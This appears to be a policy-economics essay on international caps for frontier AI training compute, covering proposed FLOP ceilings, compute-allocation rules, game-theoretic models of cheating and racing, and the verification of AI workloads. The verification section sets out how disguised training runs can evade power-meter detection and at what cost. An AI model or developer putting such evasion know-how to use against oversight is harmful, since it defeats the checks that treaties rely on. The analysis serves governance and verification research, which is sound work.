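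### Ceilings from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²² FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) gives an initial ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of a level that would trigger closer scrutiny, but *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists it as a ban. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Andrea Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre would both ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and require a license above 10²⁵ FLOP.

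The largest training run of known size, which produced Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculates how many runs of GPT-4's size one site could complete in a month. The last column of the table uses that figure and assumes a single run occupied the whole site.

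| Proposal | Ceiling (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 | Time at the largest data center of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 1/500 | about 2 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 1/50 | about 18 hours |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 2 times | about 2.5 months |

Some developers may already have passed 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. On that trend, the largest run of July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, would have taken about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The 10²⁴ ceiling is low even for models well behind the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the ceiling allows, and gpt-oss-120B about five times.

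The two proposals with the highest ceiling also limit processing speed. Miotti and colleagues set the limit at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and Aguirre sets it at 10²⁰. Nvidia's H100, the chip researchers use as a yardstick, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the lower limit corresponds to about 10,000 H100s. If the lower limit covers training, a developer running at full speed would need more than three years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP. In six months, it could perform only about a third of the computation used to train Grok 4.

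These speed limits could make a large data center much less valuable. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known one, which Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, has a capital cost of $35 billion and the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. If the limits apply to a whole site, that computing power is seven times Aguirre's limit and 70 times the limit of Miotti and colleagues.

A cap on the size of individual training runs directly saves developers only the money they would have spent on larger runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research, which includes training. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of its total compute, so even a complete ban on them would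 have left most of its compute spending in place.

### Which advances would survive a cap

Developers that could not train larger models would try to find better algorithms. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested how much of that work a cap would prevent. He listed 36 pretraining advances used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They include the transformer, the basic design of today's language models, and methods of dividing work among many chips. For each advance, he added up the computation in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware. He then checked which advances could have been developed under various caps.

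About half of the 36 advances could still have been developed under a cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, or under a limit of eight H100 chips. GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, one five-hundredth of the lowest ceiling in the table. Nine of the advances needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers could check without training a whole model.

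Barnett's caps were also stricter than the treaty proposals' ceiling on single runs. He limited all the computation a researcher could use in a given period, while under the proposals a developer could run any number of experiments below the ceiling.

The study has gaps that could lead it to understate the compute that advances require. It counts only published experiments, leaving out failed attempts and later tests at full scale. It also excludes the closed developers' own discoveries and everything done after pretraining. It counts the transformer and a minor adjustment as one advance each, so half of the advances could represent much more or much less than half of the progress. On the other hand, researchers with little compute would learn to use it more carefully.

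Caps may become more effective as research requires more compute. Barnett found that the median compute used for a new advance had grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding advances that needed almost none. If that growth continued, the median would reach about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and he thinks a cap at that level might then slow progress.

These results weaken the cost argument, because rivals could productively spend part of what they saved on experiments and hiring researchers. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies already running compute-heavy experiments to find the best training methods before a big run. Grok 4's developer pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller competing models such as GPT-5.

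Under a cap on training runs alone, a developer could move chips from training to running AI systems that do research. This uses inference, so it would not breach the cap. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that advances AI toward superintelligence.

### Seventy percent for customers

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested regulating how developers divide their compute, whatever the size of their training runs. Each frontier developer would use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and devote at least 25 percent to safety research that it publishes or to independent safety nonprofits. That leaves at most 5 percent for all other research, including training and AI systems that do research.

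Outside auditors would check the division. They would not have to judge whether a project was about safety, because a developer that used the safety share to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the results with its competitors. Developers would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data, since they could otherwise disguise research as sales. The AI Futures Project calls its proposals tentative and would start with a safety share of about 5 percent.

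To see how the rule could affect a developer's finances, suppose a developer pays 100 for 100 units of compute. It uses 60 units for research and 40 to serve customers, who pay 2 per unit. It takes in 80, so it loses 20.

Under the rule, the developer uses 70 units to serve customers, 25 for published safety research and 5 for other research. If the price stayed at 2, it would have revenue of 140 and a profit of 40. It loses no more than before as long as the 70 units bring in at least 80, which requires a price of at least 80/70, or about 1.14. The price can therefore fall by 43 percent before the rule makes the developer worse off. If the developer could also sell the 25 safety units, the price could fall to 0.84.

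A developer that already serves more customers can absorb a smaller fall in price. With OpenAI's even split in 2025, it could absorb a fall of at most 29 percent. Anthropic might have to turn customers away, because inference may have taken as much as 86 percent of its compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 and the safety minimum leaves no more than 75 percent for customers.

### Prices when every rival shifts at once

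If every developer started with the division in the example and made the same change, the amount of computing offered to customers would rise by 75 percent, and the price would fall from 2 until customers bought all of it.

How far it falls depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. The table is calculated on the assumption that this elasticity stays constant.

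| Elasticity of demand | New price | Revenue from 70 units | Developer's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 46 | loss of 54 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 80 | loss of 20 |
| 2 | 1.51 | 106 | profit of 6 |

If the elasticity of demand is 1, customers spend the same total at any price, so the price falls to 1.14 and the developer loses the same amount as before. Developers gain from the shift only if cheaper computing makes customers spend more in total.

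The past year's sales suggest that developers might find buyers for more computing. Spending on Amazon's Bedrock service grew rapidly while prices seem to have fallen, although the models also improved during that time. Anthropic has paid extra for short-term capacity because computing for customers was scarce, so developers could probably sell the first additional units near the old price. Whether they could sell 75 percent more is less certain.

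Demand would probably grow more slowly if models stopped improving. Companies that have barely started using AI would still have reasons to buy more, but developers could no longer charge extra for new models that do tasks the old ones couldn't. The price of a given level of performance has fallen rapidly. Developers have offset this by selling better models, and a cap would make that much harder.

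Rival models would also become more alike, which would push prices down further. The leading developers already compete closely on price. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the price of its leading Fable model by 20 percent on November 9, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later at the same prices. The match may be a coincidence, and a 20 percent cut in the example would leave the price at a comfortable 1.60. But a developer that has already paid for its chips is better off selling at any price above its running costs than leaving the chips idle, so the price could fall below 1.14 and stay there for years.

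The largest saving would come when the contracts expired. If customers wanted only the original 40 units, the developer could meet the rule with 57 units, because 40 is 70 percent of 57. It would pay 57, earn 80 at a price of 2 per unit, and make a profit of 23. This is close to the saving in the cost argument, since all the developers would buy fewer chips and none would fall behind the others.

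Developers might give up part of the saving to do more research. To do one more unit of its own research, a developer must buy 20 units of compute, using 14 to serve customers and 5 for safety. At a price of 1.14, sales to customers bring in 16, so the unit of research costs 4 instead of 1. A developer that valued research highly might accept this and sell below cost, which would drive down prices for everyone.

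### Leaders, followers and newcomers

A ceiling near the current frontier could suit the leading developers. They would not have to pay for the next fivefold increase in training compute, and most of their chips would remain useful. A newcomer could not overtake them by training a much larger model. Under either proposal with a ceiling of 10²⁷, it would also need a license long before it caught up. Such a rule would give some support to critics who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture.

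Leading developers would gain most if they could keep using models that exceeded the ceiling. Scher and colleagues propose banning new training runs but allowing continued use of current AI. If a 10²⁷ FLOP ceiling included the same allowance, rivals could match an existing model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP only by using better algorithms. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, rivals would close the gap in about three to ten months.

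A low cap would protect existing models for much longer. A developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP would need between one and a half and nearly six years of algorithmic progress to match Grok 4, and longer if the restrictions on research worked. The leading developer might therefore keep its customers but own a lot of hardware it could not fully use. Training a frontier model can take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so the expensive networks that connect a training cluster are much less useful for inference. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement they propose would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

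A high cap would benefit developers behind the leaders if the leaders stopped at the cap and the followers could catch up, but the followers would also give up the chance to overtake. Under a low cap, a follower without a large model could be stuck behind companies that had trained theirs before the agreement took effect. It would have a strong incentive to finish a large run before then, so the negotiations could briefly make the race more expensive.

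A developer that is behind and outside the agreement gains the most from a cap. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, and that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted development. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies learn partly from American models, which would no longer be improving.

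A new entrant would have trouble with the 70 percent rule because it must do research before it has anything to sell. The proposal covers only frontier companies, so a newcomer might be exempt at first. But if it used most of its compute for research, as new developers generally do, it would have to give up over nine-tenths of that research as soon as it reached the frontier. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would also affect smaller organizations, because any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

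Open-weight developers publish their models' parameters so that anyone can run them. Nearly half of the large models in data that Epoch AI collected up to 2024 were open-weight, and most of those were trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have allowed most of them, but not DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B. A ceiling of 10²⁵ would allow both and prevent closed rivals from training much larger models, so it might suit open-weight developers best. The 70 percent rule would suit them worst, because many of their users run the models on other companies' chips, which would not count toward the developer's minimum.

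### Cloud owners, chipmakers and investors

Cloud owners have some protection from a cap because they can rent their chips to someone else. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they divided it evenly between research and inference, as OpenAI did, their research used less than a quarter of the world's total. Stopping all of that research would put its compute on the rental market. Rents would fall, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which own little hardware, would have to keep paying under their existing contracts. The cloud owners would lose income when those contracts came up for renewal.

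Chipmakers could lose sooner and more heavily, since their sales depend on growth in demand. Suppose the world has 100 chips, 25 of them in frontier research, and buyers plan to double both numbers within a year. If that research stops, the other users will need 150 chips and can use all 100 existing ones, so they will order 50 new chips instead of 100. Orders fall by half even though only a quarter of the chips were in frontier research. This example leaves out replacements for worn-out chips and any new buyers attracted by lower prices, so it probably overstates the loss.

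A limit on chip production might hurt chipmakers less than a limit on training. Al Ramiah and colleagues include production quotas among their possible mechanisms. A quota would reduce the number of chips sold, but manufacturers could charge more for each one because chips would be scarcer.

A cap would affect investors differently depending on what they own. Those with shares in several competing developers would gain if the companies stopped spending money to take customers from one another, while those who own only a developer that is behind would lose the chance of it overtaking the leaders. For Google and Amazon, a cap would have opposite effects on the value of their stakes in Anthropic and on their sales of chips to it. OpenAI's backers have accepted large losses in the hope of later profits, so they might reject a cap that reduced the losses but removed the prospect of those profits.

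### Inducements to join

Access to advanced chips is the main reward on offer. Belfield (2024) suggests in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that only countries with certified regulation should be able to import these chips. Governments could also prevent a company that refused oversight from building a large cluster. Scher and colleagues would offer new members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and threaten holdouts with sanctions.

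Chip access is worth most to a country or company that cannot get chips elsewhere. It would be worth little to Google, which designs its own. A lower cap also makes chip access less valuable, because a developer limited to small training runs wants additional chips mainly to serve customers.

Governments could instead compensate developers directly. If the price in the worked example fell to 1, the developer would lose 30 under the rule instead of 20, so a payment of 10 would cover the difference. Alternatively, a government could buy the published safety research. If it paid 1 for each of the 25 units, the price could fall to about 0.79 before the developer was worse off. Voters would get research in return for their money, though they might resent paying companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Payments based on lost profits would also encourage developers to exaggerate what they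 had planned to earn.

Sharing a facility would eliminate duplicate work. Belfield proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and AI companies carry out frontier training runs together, starting with a pilot project. He thinks a single run could require data centers that cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. If three developers would each have spent the same amount on similar runs, sharing one run of that size would cut their combined spending by two-thirds.

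A leader with better methods would want more than a third of the benefit. The partners would also be selling the same model, so they would compete harder on price unless they divided the market, which would probably be illegal. A shared project therefore appeals most to developers that are roughly equal, or to followers that can no longer afford to train alone.

### How the agreement ends

Developers and governments will be more willing to join if they know how to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a compute limit that lasts five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could withdraw earlier with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone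 has built a frontier data center. This short notice is meant to let members stay ahead of an outsider that is building one.

Developers would also save less if the cap were easy to exit. Finke warns that developers who expect the cap to expire will use the final period to prepare for a new race. AI chips may stay competitive for only three to five years, so a developer would have little reason to keep idle ones for the whole term. It would buy new chips shortly before the cap ended, so part of the expense would only be postponed.

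The end of the agreement could also be dangerous. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a training run five years later would match one that used 243 times as much compute at the start. The AI Futures Project fears that suddenly releasing a large stock of compute for research would make progress extremely fast. Its earlier plan for an international agreement included "mutually assured compute destruction" to discourage members from breaking out of the agreement. Lenders would probably charge more to finance chips that a foreign government might destroy.

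Raising the limit in steps, as Finke envisages, would make the final rush less tempting. But the limit might have to fall as algorithms improve, which is why Al Ramiah and colleagues want experts to revise their threshold regularly. At the rates of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, a limit of 10²⁷ would have to fall to 10²⁴ within about two to six years to keep the same capabilities out of reach. A developer that joined because the limit was high could face a low one before its computing contracts ended.

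A falling cap would also make cheating easier, because smaller sites could exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s, but that detection becomes much harder below that size. Running at 40 percent of its theoretical speed, a site with 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, but would need almost eight years for 10²⁷ FLOP.

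## Where the comparison with arms races fails

The table compares the earlier cases with the training of frontier AI models.

| Case | Who paid | Did the asset earn revenue? | Could others count it? | Could rivals reverse a lead? | Where effort moved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British and German battleships, 1912–13 | Taxpayers | No | Yes | Yes, over years | The German army | Germany refused a pause |
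| Battleships, 1922 | Taxpayers | No | Yes | Yes, over years | Cruisers, carriers, submarines | Limits lasted until 1936 |
| Missile defenses, 1972 | Taxpayers | No | Yes, by satellite | Yes | Research | Limits lasted until 2002 |
| Missile launchers, 1972 | Taxpayers | No | Yes, by satellite | Yes, in about five years | More warheads per missile | Launchers frozen, warheads multiplied |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Taxpayers | No | Yes, with inspectors | Yes | Unclear | Both sides destroyed them |
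| Cigarette commercials, 1971 | Companies | Only by taking rivals' customers | Yes | Mostly | Print, billboards, promotions | Spending recovered by 1975 |
| Diesel fluid tanks, 2009 | Carmakers | Yes, as part of the car | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Fines of €875 million |
| Formula One, since 2021 | Teams and their owners | Only by beating other teams | Yes, by audit | Yes, every season | Exempt spending | The cap has held |
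| Frontier AI training | Investors, customers, technology companies' other businesses | Yes | Chips yes, their use only partly | Unknown | Algorithms, experiments, inference | No agreement |

In most of the older arms races, a rival that fell behind could catch up, outsiders could count whatever the agreement limited, and spending more did little to increase what the winner stood to gain. None of these conditions is certain to hold for AI. But they did not guarantee a deal, since the race between Britain and Germany to build battleships met all three in 1912 and Germany still refused.

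### Spending that earns revenue

A battleship earned its owner nothing. AI models bring in revenue, and some of it comes from customers who would otherwise have bought nothing. To include this in the contest between two firms for a prize of 100, let each unit that either firm spends add k to the size of the market. If one firm spends x and its rival spends y, the first firm's profit is

(100 + k(x + y)) × x/(x + y) − x = 100 × x/(x + y) − (1 − k)x.

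Market growth reduces a firm's net cost per unit of spending from 1 to 1 − k. As long as k is below 1, each firm spends 25/(1 − k) in an open race. If k is 0.5, each firm spends 50, twice what it spent before, but still earns 25 because the extra spending uses up all the additional revenue. Under a cap of 10, each firm earns 50 − 5 = 45. The cap is therefore worth 20 to each firm, compared with 15 when spending added nothing to the market.

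Moderate revenue thus makes a cap more valuable but also makes cheating more tempting. With k at 0.5, a firm that breaks the cap makes a one-time gain of about 15.3 instead of 6.8. The agreement lasts only if the firms value next period's profit at least 0.43 times as much as this period's, up from 0.31.

If k is above 1, each unit of spending earns more than it costs whatever the rival does, so the firms spend as much as they can finance, and a cap lowers their profit. With k at 1.5, each firm's profit is 55 if spending is capped at 10, but 70 if both spend 40.

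In practice, the first compute purchases probably add more to the market than later ones. Suppose the first 60 units the firms together buy add 1.5 each, and every unit after that adds 0.5. Without a cap, each firm spends 80 and earns a profit of 40. A cap of 30 per firm raises that profit to 65, while a cap of 10 raises it only to 55. These firms would therefore prefer a moderate limit to either a very strict one or none.

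Nobody has measured k for AI. Anthropic's $1.72 of revenue per dollar of compute doesn't measure it, because that revenue includes sales taken from rivals and because an average doesn't show what one more dollar would earn. For chips that serve waiting customers, k is probably above 1. It could be well below 1 for a training run that produces a model much like a competitor's, so a cap on such runs could save money.

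In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms in a position similar to one where k is above 1. As in their earlier model, research is free and a disaster would end both firms' profits, but here both firms also earn more if they advance equally. Slowing down saves them no money, but they may do so for fear of a disaster. The risk begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of the level of safety, which improves steadily.

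Suppose that, at full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 30 percent a year and its rival's progress lowers it by 20 percent. Safety improves at half the firms' top speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year. If both pace themselves to keep level with safety, their profits grow by 5 percent. Racing adds 5 points of growth, so they will pace themselves only if racing carries a risk of disaster of at least 5 percent a year. Between 5 and 15 percent, both racing and pacing are stable, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. Above 15 percent, pacing is stable and racing is not. A profitable developer that puts the risk at 2 percent a year has no selfish reason to slow down in this model, even if its rival offers to do the same.

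### A lead that lasts

In past arms races, rivals could catch up with the leader, as they could when the United States was ahead in missiles with multiple warheads. But an AI developer might gain a permanent lead if its models build better successors.

In the original contest, without the extra revenue, each firm earns 40 a period under the cap, 25 in an open race, and 46.8 in the period when it breaks the cap. If each firm values next period's profit at 0.9 of this period's, keeping the cap forever is worth 40/(1 − 0.9) = 400.

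Now suppose that a firm that breaks the cap has a probability q of winning the whole prize of 100 in every later period. If it fails, the open race resumes. One unit of profit in every later period is worth 9 today, so cheating is worth

46.8 + 9 × (100q + 25(1 − q)) = 271.8 + 675q.

This exceeds 400 once q passes about 0.19, so a firm that sees a one-in-five chance of a permanent lead will break the cap.

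Patience makes an ordinary cap easy to sustain, but it hardly helps here. Even if the firms value next period's profit at 0.99 of this period's, the cap fails at a q of about 0.20, because the cheater's gain lasts as long as the savings do. The cap would hold somewhat better if the lead were expensive to keep. If the winner had to go on spending 25 a period, a firm would cheat only if q were above about 0.28.

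Firms' beliefs about the chance of a permanent lead matter as much as the true chance. A developer that thinks a permanent lead is unlikely may still refuse a cap if it suspects that its rival thinks one is more likely.

States may be less likely to gain a decisive military advantage from winning the race than advocates of racing assume. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, would give its first owner such an advantage only if it arrived as a sudden leap and could defeat nuclear deterrence. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that progress so far has been gradual enough for rivals to follow. Recursive self-improvement is the main reason to think this could change.

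Secrecy makes a lasting lead easier to gain. Developers use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may find out about a breach late. Fudenberg and Koh calculate how long such a delay can be before pacing breaks down. With the growth rates above and a discount rate of 20 percent a year, their formula gives about eight months if firms believe racing carries a 6 percent annual risk of disaster, and about four years if they believe the risk is 10 percent.

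A leader that expects its advantage to last also has little reason to let anyone monitor it. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* makes this point about a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. The country behind might welcome warning of the other's runs, but the leader would be giving away part of its advantage. Monitoring is more attractive when neither side is sure that a lead would last.

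### Telling training from inference

AI chips are harder to check than missile silos, because an inspector has to find them and then learn what they are doing.

Even finding AI chips is difficult. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has located the sites of about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Epoch AI relied on public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments could presumably do better.

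Once inspectors have found a data center, they need to tell training from inference. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates, while chips that answer different users can work separately. Traffic between chips can therefore help inspectors tell the two apart, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that advances in training across distant sites may make this method useless.

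Reinforcement learning is even harder to recognize, because the model spends much of its training writing practice answers with the same software that serves customers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports measurements in which writing the answers took 49 percent of the time in each training step, and 58 percent when the model reasoned for longer.

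Electric current is a promising alternative because inspectors can measure it without trusting the operator's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary training and inference on 17 models and of 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier told these three kinds of work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even on models it had not seen before. Disguising training made it harder to detect in some cases, but also slowed it down.

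In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), software learned what permitted work looked like on one chip and raised an alarm at anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site that monitored 10,000 chips separately would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The test used a very small model, and the method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the operator trains a model while inspectors make that recording, the software may miss later training without any sign of a problem.

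A single meter for a whole building would be easier to install. Large training runs alternate about once a second between heavy computation and communication, and the building's power use rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that tracks this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulated data, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs that operators had not tried to hide. The most effective disguise often hid a run for five minutes at a time, but over a day the method still detected at least 87 percent of runs that used it. In small-scale training, that disguise raised the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267 percent. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real data center, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false detections.

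If these costs hold at full scale, they would deter ordinary cheating even when the meter failed to detect it. In the worked example, a firm gains 6.8 by secretly exceeding the cap. If hiding the excess makes each unit above the cap cost 93 percent more, the gain falls to about 0.7. At 150 percent more, it disappears. But the extra cost would hardly deter a firm that hoped for a permanent lead, because the value of q at which it cheats would rise only from 0.19 to 0.20.

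The tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready for use in a treaty. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, the blogger David (in Somerville) (2026) writes that a pause in training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, with inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off. Better tools would let the data centers reopen for inference, which would make an agreement much cheaper for developers because they could keep their sales.

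Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two tasks that verification tools might perform. One is to confirm that chips only run permitted models, which would support a complete pause in training. The other, which Lui considers more technically demanding, is to confirm that training stays below a compute limit.

Developers could begin by regularly reporting how much compute they use for research, safety and customers, and having outside auditors check the figures, as *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) says that strong auditing could probably keep the error to about 6 percent, but that a basic version would not withstand determined cheating. In the paper's example, research on new capabilities falls from 66 to 20 percent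 of a company's compute. If the error is a share of all compute, an auditor could check that change reasonably well, but the error would be larger than the entire 5 percent that the AI Futures Project's proposal would leave for such research.

More intrusive checks would also reveal more secrets. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspectors could determine whether a tremor was a test or an earthquake, but they could also spy. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspectors. An inspector who examines a training run may learn how to train a better model, whereas counting missile silos reveals little about how to build a missile.

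### Investors and governments that keep paying

In 1921, American taxpayers were paying for battleships, and they could complain to Congress, which could stop the building. Investors pay for much of the AI race. They can sell their shares if they dislike the expense, but many bought them because they expected the company to win. Holland & Knight lists directors' duties to shareholders and private lawsuits among the legal risks of a pacing agreement. A chief executive who would like the race to cost less may therefore have trouble joining such an agreement.

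The White House accord of September 2026 left AI companies' commercial reasons to keep testing new capabilities as they were. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed it, but according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the companies wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt controls and audits.

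Government subsidies can increase spending in the race. Suppose a government pays half of each firm's spending in the original contest. Each firm then spends 50 instead of 25, of which the government pays 25, and still makes a profit of 25. Capping each firm's spending at 10 would raise its profit to 45 and save public money. But a government that wants the technology for military reasons might not allow the firms to accept a cap.

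Officials might keep funding AI research even if they thought the race was dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that they could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable. But a government can also stop research it funds, without an antitrust exemption. Public funding would therefore make a limit harder to reach while officials wanted to race, and easier once they changed their minds.

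### When the winner loses too

The differences so far mostly make a limit harder to agree on, but the danger of losing control of AI makes agreement easier. Navies in a battleship race did not face this danger from their own ships. If an AI developer lost control of its system, it would suffer along with everyone else, even if it had won the race.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the reason for racing to build superintelligence, the belief that it would give the winner an enormous advantage, is also a reason to fear winning. If superintelligence could defeat a great power's armed forces, it could also defeat its owner's forces. And if it gave a decisive advantage only because it improved very suddenly, its owner would have little time to learn to control it.

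The researcher Katja Grace has argued for years that AI is not clearly an arms race. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she proposed that people who feared a dangerous machine should consider preventing it, not just building a safer one first. Writing in Time in 2023, she compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully, but each person is tempted to run because others might run less carefully. She added that most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, although the companies' investors and researchers do.

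In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what would benefit them. Champions who compete at chess when all the prizes are for checkers are making a mistake. Likewise, the fact that companies are hurrying to build AI does not prove that hurrying is in their interest. The distinction matters because developers use the supposed race to justify risks to other people and to dismiss attempts at coordination.

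Unlike the people on the ice in Grace's analogy, a developer earns revenue from each new model, long before anyone knows whether the final one will be dangerous. If the yearly risk is low enough, racing is in its financial interest, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Grace's argument is therefore strongest for the final steps toward superintelligence and weaker for next year's product.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, models when restraint is in a state's own interest. Two states each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each state loses C. A state that pauses creates no such risk but is less likely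 to win.

Uncertainty about the outcome, written σ, determines how much speed matters. For evenly matched states, pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × 0.5 − 1.

Pausing is the best reply to a rival that races if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × 0.5 − 1.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
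|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses whatever the other does. Between these two ratios, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause. Roussel and colleagues call this world "Trust".

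A large gap between the states produces a fourth world, "Subversion". A leader whose advantage is three times σ is so likely to win that it will pause even if its rival races. The rival keeps racing unless C is above about 3.9.

The weakest assumption is that both states consider a catastrophe equally bad. Suppose one rates the harm at 5 and the other at 1, with the values in the first row. The second state races whatever the first does. The first would have paused alongside a cautious rival, but it races against this one too. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding unequal beliefs to the model and acknowledge that it has only two players, who choose once.

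They argue that concern about AI is growing, so the values of C that states use should be rising. Most of their evidence is open letters, American opinion polls and new safety institutes. President Trump has since called such fear a hoax. The model leaves out revenue and expenses, so it supports the argument for a limit based on fear but not the one based on cost.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, reached a similar conclusion in an essay of early 2026. He thinks AI may be less like a prisoner's dilemma than a stag hunt, a game in which each hunter will help catch a stag if the others do but will otherwise chase a rabbit alone. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes.

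Whether the country should hold back depends on how it values a world led by its rival. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a world led by the country itself 100, and a world led by its rival 20. If neither side rushes, the expected value of surviving is midway between the last two, at 60. With a 0.9 chance of avoiding extinction, mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54. Rushing alone lowers that chance to 0.5 and is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, so the country holds back as long as its rival does. But if the country considers the rival's world as bad as extinction, restraint is worth only 0.9 × 50 = 45, and it rushes. It switches to rushing when it values the rival's world below about 11. Propaganda that makes a rival's victory seem as bad as extinction can therefore turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

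Like the KU Leuven model, this example fails if one country doubts the risk. Carlsmith adds that such a country wouldn't want an agreement either. He also thinks an international body would struggle to approve new models, because it would need to see secret methods and its staff might pass them to a rival.

He worries most that restraint could concentrate power. A worldwide limit might need a single joint project, or one country strong enough to enforce it on everyone else. Democracies might also lose their lead to authoritarian states.

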